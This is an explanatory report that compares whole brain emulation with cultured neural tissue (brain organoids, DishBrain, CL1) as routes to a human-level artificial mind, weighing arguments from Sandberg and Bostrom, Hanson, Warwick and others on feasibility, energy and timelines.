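# Brain Emulation or Cultured Neural Tissue: Which Route to an Artificial Mind Is Expected First

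## The two routes and what counts as arriving first

Researchers could draw on biology to build an artificial mind in two ways. Whole brain emulation (emulation, for short) would copy a particular brain into software. Scientists would map the brain's cells and their connections, and a computer would run a model of the map. The other route starts with cultured neural tissue, which consists of living neurons and supporting cells grown in a laboratory, outside any body. Researchers would enlarge this tissue, connect it to a computer and train it. Both routes are still far from producing a human mind, and which arrives first depends partly on what counts as arriving.

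A neuron is a cell that passes information to other cells. Most neurons have a cell body, an axon that carries signals away from it, and dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, according to BrainFacts' *The Neuron* (2012). Two neurons connect at a synapse, where the sending cell releases chemicals called neurotransmitters into a small gap and receptors on the receiving cell pick them up. Learning and memory depend mainly on changes in these synapses. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), an article by a group based largely at Johns Hopkins University, puts the number of neurons in a human brain at 86 to 100 billion. It gives the number of synapses as 125 trillion in one place and more than a thousand trillion in another, which shows how loose such estimates are.

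### Growing neural tissue

Pluripotent stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body. Laboratories obtain them from embryos or make them by reprogramming ordinary cells, typically from skin. To grow neural tissue, researchers gather stem cells into small clumps and keep them floating in a liquid medium or embedded in a gel. Over weeks and months, the cells divide, specialise into neurons and supporting cells, and sort themselves into structures that resemble parts of a developing brain. The resulting tissue, called a brain organoid, is usually no more than a few millimetres across. Researchers can add chemicals to steer it towards one region, such as the cortex or the retina, and can join organoids of different regions into an "assembloid". An older method spreads neurons in a flat layer on a dish. Electrodes can reach them easily, but the layer has little of a brain's structure.

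In *A nomenclature consensus for nervous system organoids and assembloids*, Paşca, Arlotta and colleagues (2022) set out this vocabulary and asked other scientists to stop using "mini-brain" and "brain-in-a-dish", which they consider inaccurate and confusing. An organoid reproduces some features of a brain region but lacks the layout of a whole brain.

The Johns Hopkins group coined the term "organoid intelligence" for a research programme that would use organoids for learning and computing. Its plan contains five stages, which any version of the tissue route would have to go through:

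1. Researchers grow the tissue to a useful size with the right mixture of cells. The group's own organoids measured under half a millimetre and held fewer than 100,000 cells, which makes each about one three-millionth the size of a human brain.
2. They keep it alive. In tissue without blood vessels, nutrients soak in to a depth of only about 0.3 millimetres, and cells further down starve. Perfusion would reach those cells by supplying the tissue through vessels or channels and not only from its surface.
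3. They connect it to a computer, usually through a microelectrode array, a grid of tiny electrodes that stimulates neurons and records their electrical activity.
4. They teach it. The favoured set-up is a closed loop, in which the tissue's output changes the input it receives next, so that different responses have different consequences and the synapses can adjust.
5. They read the answer, which means working out what a pattern of electrical activity stands for, probably with the help of machine learning.

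A laboratory could complete all five stages and still have something well short of a mind. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* describes the goal as making a brain cell culture more like a computer, in the hope of building devices that learn from few examples and use little power. Tissue that sorted sensor readings using less electricity than a chip would be a success for biological computing, even if it could not understand a sentence or plan an afternoon.

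### Copying a brain into software

Emulation starts from a brain that already works. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for the field after a workshop in Oxford the year before. Their central hypothesis is that nobody has to understand how the whole brain produces thought. Modellers need an inventory of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and the behaviour of the whole should emerge when the model runs. (They concede that some understanding is necessary anyway, to know which data matter and to test the result.) The work again falls into five stages:

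1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its fine structure in place.
2. They cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, in most projects so far with an electron microscope. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that scans would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. This stage destroys the brain.
3. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron through them. People then correct its errors, a job that the field calls proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.
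4. Modellers give each neuron and synapse on the map a set of equations. The simplest treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the sum passes a threshold, while more detailed ones follow the ion channels in its membrane.
5. A computer runs the whole model, together with a simulated or robotic body. The body matters because people whom experimenters deprive of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect long-running emulations to need one too.

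*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a step before these, which is to record the brain's activity while the animal is alive. A wiring map alone leaves many properties of the cells unknown, such as how readily each one fires. Recordings help determine those values and give modellers data to test the finished model against. In humans, such recordings come from clinical settings and cover only tiny volumes, so emulating a person would require inferring much of the brain's function from its structure.

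The tissue route uses living neurons, so researchers do not need to write equations for how they behave. Grown tissue, however, has neither the layout of an adult brain nor any experience, and researchers would have to supply both. Emulation starts with a preserved adult brain, which contains both, but researchers have to recover them from dead tissue and then write the rules that govern how the neurons behave.

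### Emulation and simulation

A brain simulation, in the usual broad sense, is any computer model of neural activity, whether or not it matches a particular brain. Emulation is a much stricter notion, and Sandberg and Bostrom give it a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. Its next state depends on its input I and its present state through some rule f, and its output O depends on its state through a rule g:

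x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. Under their strict definitions, the model simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same as the brain's rule f apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings match.

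Taken literally, this definition is too strict for any brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer version, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would do something the original person might equally well have done, rather than repeat what that person went on to do.

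Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

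A simulation can approach the size of a human brain without being an emulation. Large clusters of processors have run models at that scale, but the models used simplified cells, and no one has a wiring map of the human brain to put into them. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as covering a "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. They also grade its connections, cell types, capacity to change with experience, chemical signalling and resolution in time. A model that meets their minimum on all of these is still only a candidate, because how faithfully it predicts the real brain's behaviour has to be measured separately.

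The phrase "the same rule" depends on an assumption about detail, since no one proposes to copy every atom. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have scale separation, a term from physics meaning that events above some scale don't depend on the details below it, much as a computer's logic doesn't depend on the path of each electron. If that scale is whole neurons, or the chemistry of synapses, a model at that level can be an emulation. If no such scale exists, they accept that emulation is infeasible. Cultured tissue avoids this risk because it contains every level of detail.

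Two neighbouring fields, neuromorphic AI and conventional AI, belong to neither route. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) separates work that uses living neural cells from work that only borrows ideas from them. Neuromorphic AI only borrows ideas. Its chips and programs may, for example, signal in brief spikes as neurons do, but they do not copy any particular brain. Conventional AI, which includes today's language models, runs on digital hardware and involves neither copying nor growing a brain.

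### Three bars for "first"

If "first" meant performing one simple task, the question would be more or less settled. Flat layers of cultured cortical neurons have already changed their activity in a goal-directed way inside a simulated game, and models of the worm and the fruit fly (for which a complete wiring map exists) reproduce or predict particular behaviours such as feeding and grooming. But such results are easy to overinterpret. Paşca and colleagues point out that cells in a retinal organoid respond to light, but that nobody should conclude from this that the organoid sees. They ask scientists to define exactly what the cells do before using words like "learning" and "intelligence". The organoid intelligence group defines learning, for now, as a response pattern that appears more often after a stimulus and persists, but a system could meet this definition and be able to do almost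 nothing else.

Matching an animal's behaviour is a more serious test, and Sandberg and Bostrom base their milestones on it. They start with *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, then move to an insect or snail that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. They also propose training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. No existing model fully meets this standard. Zanichelli and colleagues rated published simulations on ten dimensions and found none that scored highly on all ten.

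The animal test, though, is a lopsided way to compare the two routes. Observers can compare an emulation with the animal it copies. Tissue grown from human stem cells corresponds to no animal, so a culture that steered a robot as ably as a mouse steers itself would match the mouse only in behaviour. Emulation might well win by a wide margin at the level of a worm or a fly, but we would learn little from that about which route will reach the human level first, because a human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm.

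In this report, a route "arrives" when it produces a system that matches the range of human cognition. This is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation, which has the full range of typical human behaviour and capacity to learn. That range includes handling new situations and continuing to learn over years, both of which Zanichelli and colleagues put at the top of their scales for behaviour. Early emulations may run more slowly than a brain, but a slow one would still count. The system also does not have to resemble a particular person, which is a goal of emulation but cannot apply to cultured tissue that is not a copy of anyone's brain. Forecasts of the first worm emulation, or of the first commercial processor with living cells in it, concern events other than arrival.

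Two earlier sources set the bar by performance. In *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with a neuroscientist from the Oxford workshop, the interviewer asks about emulations that could fill a human social role, for instance by doing every task in an ordinary job. The interviewer chose that criterion expressly to leave consciousness aside. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first wrote in 1997, defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. That bar is far above the human range, but the definition doesn't depend on what the intellect is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue". The definition also leaves open whether such an intellect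 would have experiences.

"Mind" has the same limited meaning here and refers to what a system can do. Whether the system is conscious, in the sense of having experiences at all, is a separate question that no test of performance can settle on either route. An emulation could hold down a job and describe its moods while people still disagreed about whether it felt anything. Sandberg and Bostrom place conscious experience on a level of its own and decline to examine it, although they think an apparently successful emulation would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states. With living tissue, the question may come up much sooner. A culture might have some rudimentary experience even if it failed every test of cognition. The Johns Hopkins group already asks whether organoids could feel pain, and concedes that scientists have no agreed criteria for telling.

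## The case that grown brain tissue comes first

The case for tissue starts from the fact that human brains develop without anyone designing them, mapping their connections or writing equations for their neurons. An embryo's cells divide, specialise and connect by following a genome, and the resulting brain can learn to talk. If laboratories can start the same process from stem cells and sustain it for long enough, they could have working circuits well before anyone understands brains in enough detail to copy one.

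Supporters usually add that neurons do the computing themselves, so this route doesn't need a computer powerful enough to emulate a brain, and that neurons use very little energy. They also note that cultures can already do simple things, such as steering a paddle in a video game. On this view, the remaining work is to grow the tissue and train it.

### Circuits that build themselves

There is good but limited evidence that brain tissue can assemble itself. Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has kept brain organoids alive for seven years, The New York Times (2025) reported. Their neurons connected to one another and started to fire. The neurons' genes switched on and off much as they do in a foetus, and the neurons in a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a child of that age. Each organoid holds up to two million cells and can contain more neurons than a honeybee's brain.

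The Johns Hopkins group that launched the organoid intelligence programme wants to use this "self-assembled machinery". *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, by Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues, reports that about 40% of the axons in the group's organoids have myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up signals, compared with about 50% in a human brain. Another laboratory's organoids have formed layers like those of the cortex and produced electrical rhythms comparable to those of preterm babies.

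Organoids therefore form cell types, local connections and some layering on their own, but not the overall plan of a brain. The group concedes that their circuits are not complex enough for higher brain functions. In an embryo, chemical signals from neighbouring tissue give cells information about their position. One experiment described in the article imitated this by joining an early organoid to a cluster of cells that secrete a signalling protein, and the organoid then developed distinct front-to-back and top-to-bottom axes.

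That result is encouraging, but it also weakens the claim that the tissue route requires no understanding, because somebody had to know which signal was missing. Researchers may not need to understand how circuits produce thought, but they still need to understand how an embryo lays those circuits out, at least wherever cultured tissue doesn't form them on its own.

### Warwick's robot and his forecast

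Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics then at the University of Reading, made bold forecasts about cultured brains well before the word "organoid" became common. The university's *Robot with a Biological Brain* (2008) announced a small wheeled robot that his team had connected to a dish of living neurons. The project's modest stated aims were to see how memories form and eventually to understand conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and stroke.

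Warwick, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics*, explains how the robot worked. His team grew 100,000 to 150,000 neurons from the cortex of rodent foetuses on an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes, where the neurons connected spontaneously. The researchers then stimulated each electrode in turn to find a usable pair of electrodes. Neurons near the second electrode had to respond to a pulse at the first more than 60% of the time, and to pulses at any other electrode no more than 20% of the time. When the robot's sonar detected a wall, the computer sent a pulse to the first electrode, and the robot turned if activity followed at the second.

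The researchers found an existing pathway and assigned a meaning to each end of it, so the cells didn't work out for themselves that the robot should avoid walls. Warwick does report some improvement over time, because pathways that the robot used often tended to grow stronger. He calls this learning "due to habit". The researchers were still in the early stages of investigating learning from reward and punishment. Sometimes the culture failed to respond, and sometimes the robot turned when there was no wall.

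From this he projected that moving from flat to three-dimensional cultures would give about 30 million neurons, and he wrote that it seemed realistic to expect billions within a few years. He doesn't show his arithmetic for the 30 million, but a square sheet of 100,000 cells has about 316 on each side, and a cube with sides that long would hold roughly that many. Cells in the middle of such a cube would starve without perfusion. He also asked whether robots with a million times more neurons than a person should make all future decisions. His best-known line, that "in the near future" we will see thinking robots with brains not very dissimilar to ours, is usually dated to 2016, when MIT Technology Review ran an excerpt from the essay, but the essay is from about 2013.

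The forecast has held up poorly so far. The best-known later experiment with flat cultures used about a million cells per array, according to *Playing Brains*, an article on its ethics. Arlotta's organoids have two million cells, which is one-fifteenth of Warwick's 30 million and far short of billions. The tasks have progressed from avoiding walls to playing video games and balancing a pole, but PsyPost describes current systems as having a simple capacity to respond and adapt, with nothing resembling higher cognition. Warwick seems to have been wrong to treat the number of neurons as the main obstacle and to assume that number would rise quickly.

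### Useful computing or a mind

Supporters make a weak claim, that living neurons will make useful computers, and a strong claim, that they will produce a mind before any other approach does. They often use evidence for the weak claim to support the strong one.

The organoid intelligence programme mostly makes the weak claim. Besides energy use, its main argument is that brains can learn from few examples. People learn to tell "same" from "different" after about ten examples and honeybees after about a hundred, whereas a machine-learning system in 2018 still failed after ten million. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, trained on 160,000 games, which would take a person more than 175 years to play at five hours a day. The AI systems in these comparisons all predate today's language models. The comparisons are also with whole brains that have evolved and grown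 up in the world. Nobody has shown that an organoid can learn as quickly as a honeybee, even if the organoid has more neurons.

The group's immediate goal is to grow an organoid of about 10 million cells. It says the programme aims to recreate only functions related to learning, cognition and computing, not human consciousness.

Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, has made both claims. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which cultured neurons played a version of the video game Pong. The paper's introduction makes the strong claim, which rarely appears in scientific journals, that a general form of "synthetic biological intelligence" may, in theory, arrive before artificial general intelligence because biological systems are efficient and are products of evolution. That sentence is about conventional AI and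 doesn't mention emulation, and the experiment didn't test its claim. The "sentience" in the title means only responsiveness to sensory impressions, a definition that a very simple system could meet.

Cortical Labs's business depends on the weak claim. Its CL1, a box containing living human neurons and the equipment that keeps them alive, costs around $35,000, according to Notebookcheck. The founder, Hon Weng Chong, names drug discovery, robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection as uses. Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, notes that neither Cortical Labs nor its Swiss competitor FinalSpark is trying to rebuild the brain. FinalSpark's co-founder Fred Jordan told Spichak that in ten years biocomputers will be far more useful than quantum computers are today, though he considers training them the field's biggest challenge. Hartung was more cautious. He expects that a system that really learns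 might need several years of training, as people do, which would limit its uses. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream computing.

These sources are less independent than they may look. Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs and first author of the Pong paper, also co-wrote the organoid intelligence article. He holds shares in Cortical Labs, according to the article's disclosures.

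The most confident supporters of the strong claim are on internet forums. One poster argued that the fastest route to general AI would be to combine digital systems with brain organoids. Another, writing soon after the Pong result, put the chance of powerful general AI by the end of the decade at almost 100%, because they believed the experiment had confirmed the theory behind it. The post left out the development steps, the engineering hurdles and a timeline, and a commenter asked for them. If the first poster's hybrid, say a language model with an organoid attached, performed at a human level, we would also need to test it without the organoid to see how much the organoid contributed.

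Many of the people who grow the tissue don't share this goal. David Haussler, whose team trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole, says he isn't pursuing even the weak version. In UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), he says the aim is to advance brain research and treat neurological disease, not to replace robot controllers or other computers with animal brain tissue, which he says would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human cells. Sergiu Paşca of Stanford, who helped to write the field's naming rules, told The New York Times that attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is "ludicrous". Some of the most capable laboratories therefore aren't working towards the strong claim, though this doesn't prove it false.

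### How much design does a cortex need?

Bostrom argued in 1997 that a mind needs little built-in design, though his argument was about software. He asked how much neuroscience programmers would need to know to imitate the brain's basic principles in an artificial neural network. Besides fast hardware, he thought they would need the right learning rules, an adequate starting architecture and a rich stream of sensory input. His main worry was the architecture, because the project might be unexpectedly difficult if every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit.

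Bostrom thought this unlikely, because the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most high-level processing, seems to start out as a general-purpose learner. When part of it is damaged early in life, other parts can often take over. In one study, researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which then became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind since early childhood can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks very similar across regions and between species, and humans diverged from other apes too recently for evolution to have encoded much specific content in the extra tissue. Bostrom concluded that most of the specialisation in an adult brain comes from self-organisation and experience. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to imitate the basic principles by about 2012.

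Part of this argument is stronger for tissue than for software, because living neurons already follow the brain's learning rules, which a programmer would have to discover. The same is true of whatever distinguishes human cortex from a dolphin's. Bostrom suspected that the difference comes from relatively simple changes in a few basic parameters, which he could not name. Human stem cells carry those settings in their genome, whether or not anyone can identify them.

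In the ferret experiment, the auditory cortex was still connected to working eyes and the rest of a nearly normal brain. The experiment shows that one area of cortex can take on another's job under those conditions, but not whether a piece of cortex could work without that starting architecture. Bostrom makes an exception for the hippocampus, a deeper structure whose removal leaves people unable to learn new facts. A programmer who found that the model needed a hippocampus could write one, given enough knowledge of how it works, whereas a tissue laboratory would have to grow one and connect it properly. Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The New York Times that neurons evolved for specific biological tasks and that brains are not "arbitrarily flexible", so he expects attempts to build all-purpose computers from neurons to fail.

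Sensory input is an even harder problem for tissue. Bostrom thought it would be easy to supply because cameras and microphones already existed, and for software he was right. In a culture, all input has to pass through electrodes, and DishBrain used eight of them to signal the ball's position to the cells. This limit matters more if Bostrom was also right about plasticity and most of the brain's specialisation comes from experience, because a culture with hardly any experience would then specialise very little, however well its cells had grown. The cells in Arlotta's organoids matured for years without stimulation, but nobody claims that a five-year-old organoid has the knowledge of a child that age.

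### The energy claim

A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, a paper from a Johns Hopkins group, estimates that Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2022, had about the same processing speed but drew 21 megawatts, over a million times as much power. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons* reports that FinalSpark claims a similar energy advantage over digital chips for its organoids.

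However, the brain's 20 watts don't include the power used by the body that keeps it alive, and a culture needs equipment to replace that body. Each CL1 runs pumps, a gas mixer, filters and temperature control, as well as its electronics. Cortical Labs says a unit uses about 25 watts and a rack of twenty uses 800 to 1,000 watts, or 40 to 50 watts per unit including the rack's shared equipment. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* reports that the rack figure covers the life support. The number of neurons in each unit is less certain. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* gives 200,000 cells, while Notebookcheck gives about 800,000 neurons.

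A brain that uses 20 watts for 86 billion neurons spends about 0.00023 microwatts on each. At that rate the living cells in a CL1 would need between 50 and 190 microwatts in total, less than a hundred-thousandth of what the box consumes. The rest goes on machinery. Dividing the whole consumption by the number of neurons gives the following:

| | 200,000 neurons per unit | 800,000 neurons per unit |
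|---|---|---|
| Per neuron, unit alone (25 W) | 125 microwatts | 31 microwatts |
| Per neuron, with a share of the rack (40–50 W) | 200–250 microwatts | 50–63 microwatts |
| Enough units for 86 billion neurons, in racks | 17–22 megawatts | 4.3–5.4 megawatts |

At the upper end, a set of CL1s with as many neurons as a human brain would use as much power as the Frontier supercomputer. Its neurons would also be split among more than a hundred thousand separate boxes, so it wouldn't be a brain.

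This calculation is harsh, because overheads should not grow in proportion to the tissue. One pump could supply a much larger culture, and a human body supports its brain on about 100 watts in total. Supporters can fairly argue that a large, well-supplied piece of tissue would come much closer to the brain's efficiency, but that saving depends on first growing such a piece, and no existing machine has achieved it. The Johns Hopkins group also warns that cell culture has a large energy footprint relative to today's small organoids. Growing replacement neurons takes further energy, since those in a CL1 last no more than six months.

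Low power use also means little without a measure of the work done. The Next Web points out that the Singapore announcement included no benchmark and no figure for how much work the rack does per watt.

Even a proven saving would be better evidence of what a mind made of tissue would cost to run than of when it would arrive. It could bring that date forward relative to emulation only if a shortage of computing power or electricity turned out to be holding emulation back.

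### Brains in bodies

The tissue argument relies on natural development as proof that growing tissue can produce a mind. The main objection is that every mind produced this way so far came from a brain in a body. A body provides senses, a means of acting, chemical signals in the blood and, in humans, years of childhood. The genome evolved to build a brain under those conditions, and a dish provides few of them. An emulation, by contrast, would copy a brain that had already spent decades in a body.

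Supporters reply that the necessary part of having a body is feedback, which a computer can provide. Kagan and colleagues call a culture "embodied" if a boundary separates it from its environment and it receives information about the effects of its own activity. DishBrain met both conditions with a simulated paddle and ball. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* describes richer future versions, in which retinal organoids pass visual signals to brain organoids that control machines. *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* offers some support, reporting that cells and tissues respond in more goal-directed and anticipatory ways when they have sensory feedback and a way to act.

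Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who had no part in Haussler's study, draws the stronger conclusion that the capacity for adaptive computation is "intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". The reason he gave UC Santa Cruz is that targeted electrical feedback could push the pole-balancing organoids towards solving a control problem even though they had no dopamine, senses or body.

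Hengen's point is a good answer to the claim that neurons cannot adapt at all outside a body. The strong claim, however, depends on how far they can adapt, and the same experiment is weaker evidence for that. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, chose which neurons to stimulate, so part of the guidance came from software. The organoids' performance also fell back to its starting level after 45 minutes of rest. Haussler thinks that lasting improvement like that seen in animals will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning. If he is right, researchers will have to supply more of the brain's layout than the simplest version of the self-assembly argument suggests.

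## The case that brain emulation comes first

Supporters of emulation think that copying an adult brain, with its layout and learning already in place, could be quicker than growing and teaching a new one. They developed this argument mainly by comparing emulation with conventional AI, but much of it also applies to cultured tissue.

### Knowing the parts without the whole

Neuroscientists could learn how the cells in a patch of cortex connect and respond to signals without learning why evolution arranged them that way. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore hypothesise that people could emulate a brain without understanding all of it. They give the example of synchronised brain rhythms, which may help the brain combine separate features into one concept. If so, modellers would not have to program the rhythms in, because a correct model of the cells would produce them.

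How much modellers need to understand depends on the level of detail they choose. A model with one module for each brain region would be small, but modellers would have to work out what every module computes. A model of every molecule would rest on well-understood physics, but it might be impossible to run. Sandberg and Bostrom are betting that some level in between is both simple enough to understand and small enough to compute. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants placed this level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two thought an emulation might have to represent the states of protein complexes, at least at first. The first emulation may well need more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know what they can safely leave out.

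In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom described brain emulation as a formidable problem with a well-defined goal. They contrasted it with AI, where nobody could measure how far away success was. The tissue route has a difficulty similar to AI's, since nobody knows how much of a brain's layout a culture needs before it can reason.

### Hanson's argument from cell types

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who took part in the Oxford workshop, compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. Programmers can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and the program will then run even if they don't understand how it works. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that doing this for brains would take cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He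 expects all three "within roughly a century".

Modeling neurons by cell type is appealing because there may be few types. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion, cites a hypothesis by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung that a human brain has only a few hundred cell types that behave differently. If so, a few hundred models would cover all 86 billion neurons, and the scan would show which model to use for each neuron.

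Hanson also argues that each model could be fairly simple. A device that processes signals has to keep them separate from the rest of its physical state, or every change in temperature would corrupt them. He concludes that modellers need to copy only the few properties that carry signals. As evidence, he cites the artificial ears that 200,000 people already had, which work without simulating a natural ear in full physical detail (quoted in Lee 2011, *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*).

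Timothy Lee, quoted in *Signal Mappers Decouple* on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objected that one computer can emulate another only because engineers designed both. A computer's specification lists which details matter, and no such list exists for a brain. The physicist Richard Jones argued further that the basic unit of computation in biology is the molecule. Hanson answers Jones in another post, *Reply to Jones on Ems*, that evolution also produces modular designs, such as organs with separate jobs. Muscles and lungs consist of molecules too, yet engineers have built replacements for many organs without modelling each molecule.

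These replies make emulation more plausible, but an artificial ear is an easier case than a brain. Engineers knew what an ear has to do, and the device sends its signal to a living brain that can adapt to it. An emulation replaces the whole brain, which leaves nothing to compensate for its faults. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2012) dismissed the theories behind Hanson's argument as "eccentric tautologies". That is harsh, but modellers can't learn how many of the brain's properties carry signals just by calling it a signal processor, and the project's difficulty depends on that number.

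### Copying an educated adult

An emulation that is accurate enough would keep what the original person knew. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that people would have to convince a new emulation that it was an emulation, because it would remember being the human a moment before the scan. Cultured neural tissue would have no such memories, and somebody would have to raise and teach it.

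Suppose both techniques started working on the same day. Neurons in culture seem to mature at about the pace of a child's, so a tissue mind that also learned at a human pace would need about 18 years to match a school-leaver. An emulation would be loaded from a file. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a human-scale model with very simple neurons would need one to three petabytes of memory. At 100 gigabytes a second, three petabytes would load in a little over eight hours. A model a hundred times as large would take five weeks.

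The real gap would be smaller, because this comparison leaves out the time needed to make the emulation. Even after the method had worked on animals, technicians would have to scan a human brain and trace its neurons, which could take years. More funding can speed up that work, since many microscopes can image one brain at once, but it would do much less to shorten a childhood.

Slow hardware could also reduce the lead. Schons reports that a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons ran at 1/120 of natural speed. At that speed, an emulation would take more than two years to get through a week of tests, and 120 years to show that it could keep learning for a year.

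Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of the field, expects the first emulations to be generic, because no single brain will yield enough data and they will have to combine data from many people. Pooled data might capture the typical layout of a human brain, but it would probably lose memories and learned knowledge, which depend on each person's own synapses.

An emulation would still have an advantage over tissue, because a computer with power to spare could educate it faster than real time. Tyler makes this point in favor of conventional AI in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, arguing that training takes long only when a machine has to learn in the physical world. One commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests emulating an embryo and raising it in a virtual world built for learning. Living neurons run at their own speed, so a tissue mind could not be sped up this way.

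Even a perfect copy of one person's brain might need some retraining. Part of what people learn about controlling their bodies is stored in the spinal cord, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an emulated brain attached to a generic cord might spend months of its own time almost paralysed while it adapted. Scanning the person's own cord as well would avoid this, and the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons.

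### What software makes easier

Sandberg and Bostrom imagine supervisory software that makes backups, collects diagnostic data and checks for errors while an emulation runs. Researchers could save a copy, change one rule, give both versions the same input and compare the results. If the change did harm, they could go back to the saved copy. Early emulations will presumably contain many mistakes, and finding them quickly would speed up the project and improve its chance of arriving first. Nobody can duplicate a trained culture with its synapses intact, however, and its training is lost when it dies, which is why the tissue route depends so heavily on life support.

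Emulation would let researchers read the state of every simulated neuron, whereas electrodes reach only some of the cells in a culture. This advantage is smaller than it might seem. As an article in The New Atlantis points out, a detailed simulation of a complex system is as hard to understand as the system itself. Researchers could therefore see every value and still not know which one was wrong.

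Speed and mass copying matter mainly after the first emulation exists. Hanson imagines training one emulation for a job and copying it a million times, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* adds that emulations on faster hardware might think much faster than people. Running an emulation faster would shorten some tests and any schooling, but copying would not help make the first one.

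The prospect of copying an emulation could attract investors and so bring the date forward. Sandberg and Bostrom expect large companies to take an interest once the field shows enough promise, although a firm would want to be sure of owning what it developed. They also expect extra money to do more to speed up scanning and computing than to fill gaps in neuroscience. Tyler doubts that the money will come, because a technology that doesn't work yet has no applications. Computers and microscopes will improve anyway, since other industries and researchers pay for them, but automated methods for working out each cell's properties have few other backers.

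### Practising on smaller brains

Emulation researchers can test their methods on small nervous systems long before they attempt a human one. The 2008 roadmap includes steps before any whole animal, such as emulating a retina or a cluster of insect neurons from a scan. It then calls for an automated pipeline that turns tissue into a running model with little human help. Once the pipeline works on a worm or a fly, the remaining work is mostly scaling it up to a mouse and then a human.

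"Mostly" may be optimistic. Schons thinks methods for mapping connections carry over well from one species to another, but that methods for recording live activity often don't. The worm's nervous system is tiny, but it is hard to record because the worm wriggles. So even if an approach worked for a fly, it might not gather enough data from a mouse.

How much warning there would be also depends on which technology matures last. If it is computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations of larger and larger animals to appear gradually. If it is scanning resolution, image interpretation or the model of the neuron, computers will already be powerful enough when it arrives, and the field could move from simple animals to humans quite suddenly. Cultured tissue could therefore appear to be ahead for years and still arrive second.

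### Planes and pigeons

Tyler's main objection is that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology in detail. They didn't learn to fly by scanning birds, and submarines don't closely resemble fish. He also rejects Hanson's comparison of brain emulation to moving a program between computers. That method is worthwhile when the program is complicated and the emulator is simple. But he argues that most of a brain's complexity comes from the fine structure of its cells and from its environment, and that no clean line separates the program from the machine.

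Commenters on Overcoming Bias reply that people can harness a biological system without understanding it. People used carrier pigeons for thousands of years before they had planes, and horses before they had cars. One commenter thinks emulation could harness brains in the same way if a brain has a huge number of parts but only a few types of part, which repeats Hanson's claim about cells. But the pigeon example supports the tissue route at least as much, because people can grow neurons without scanning them, just as they can breed pigeons.

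Tyler's argument is strongest as a prediction that conventional AI would come first. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin looks back over 25 years and concludes that machine learning, rather than brain measurement, has led to digital intelligence. This supports Tyler's prediction but doesn't help rank emulation against cultured tissue, because both rely on biology.

### Whether a copy would have a mind

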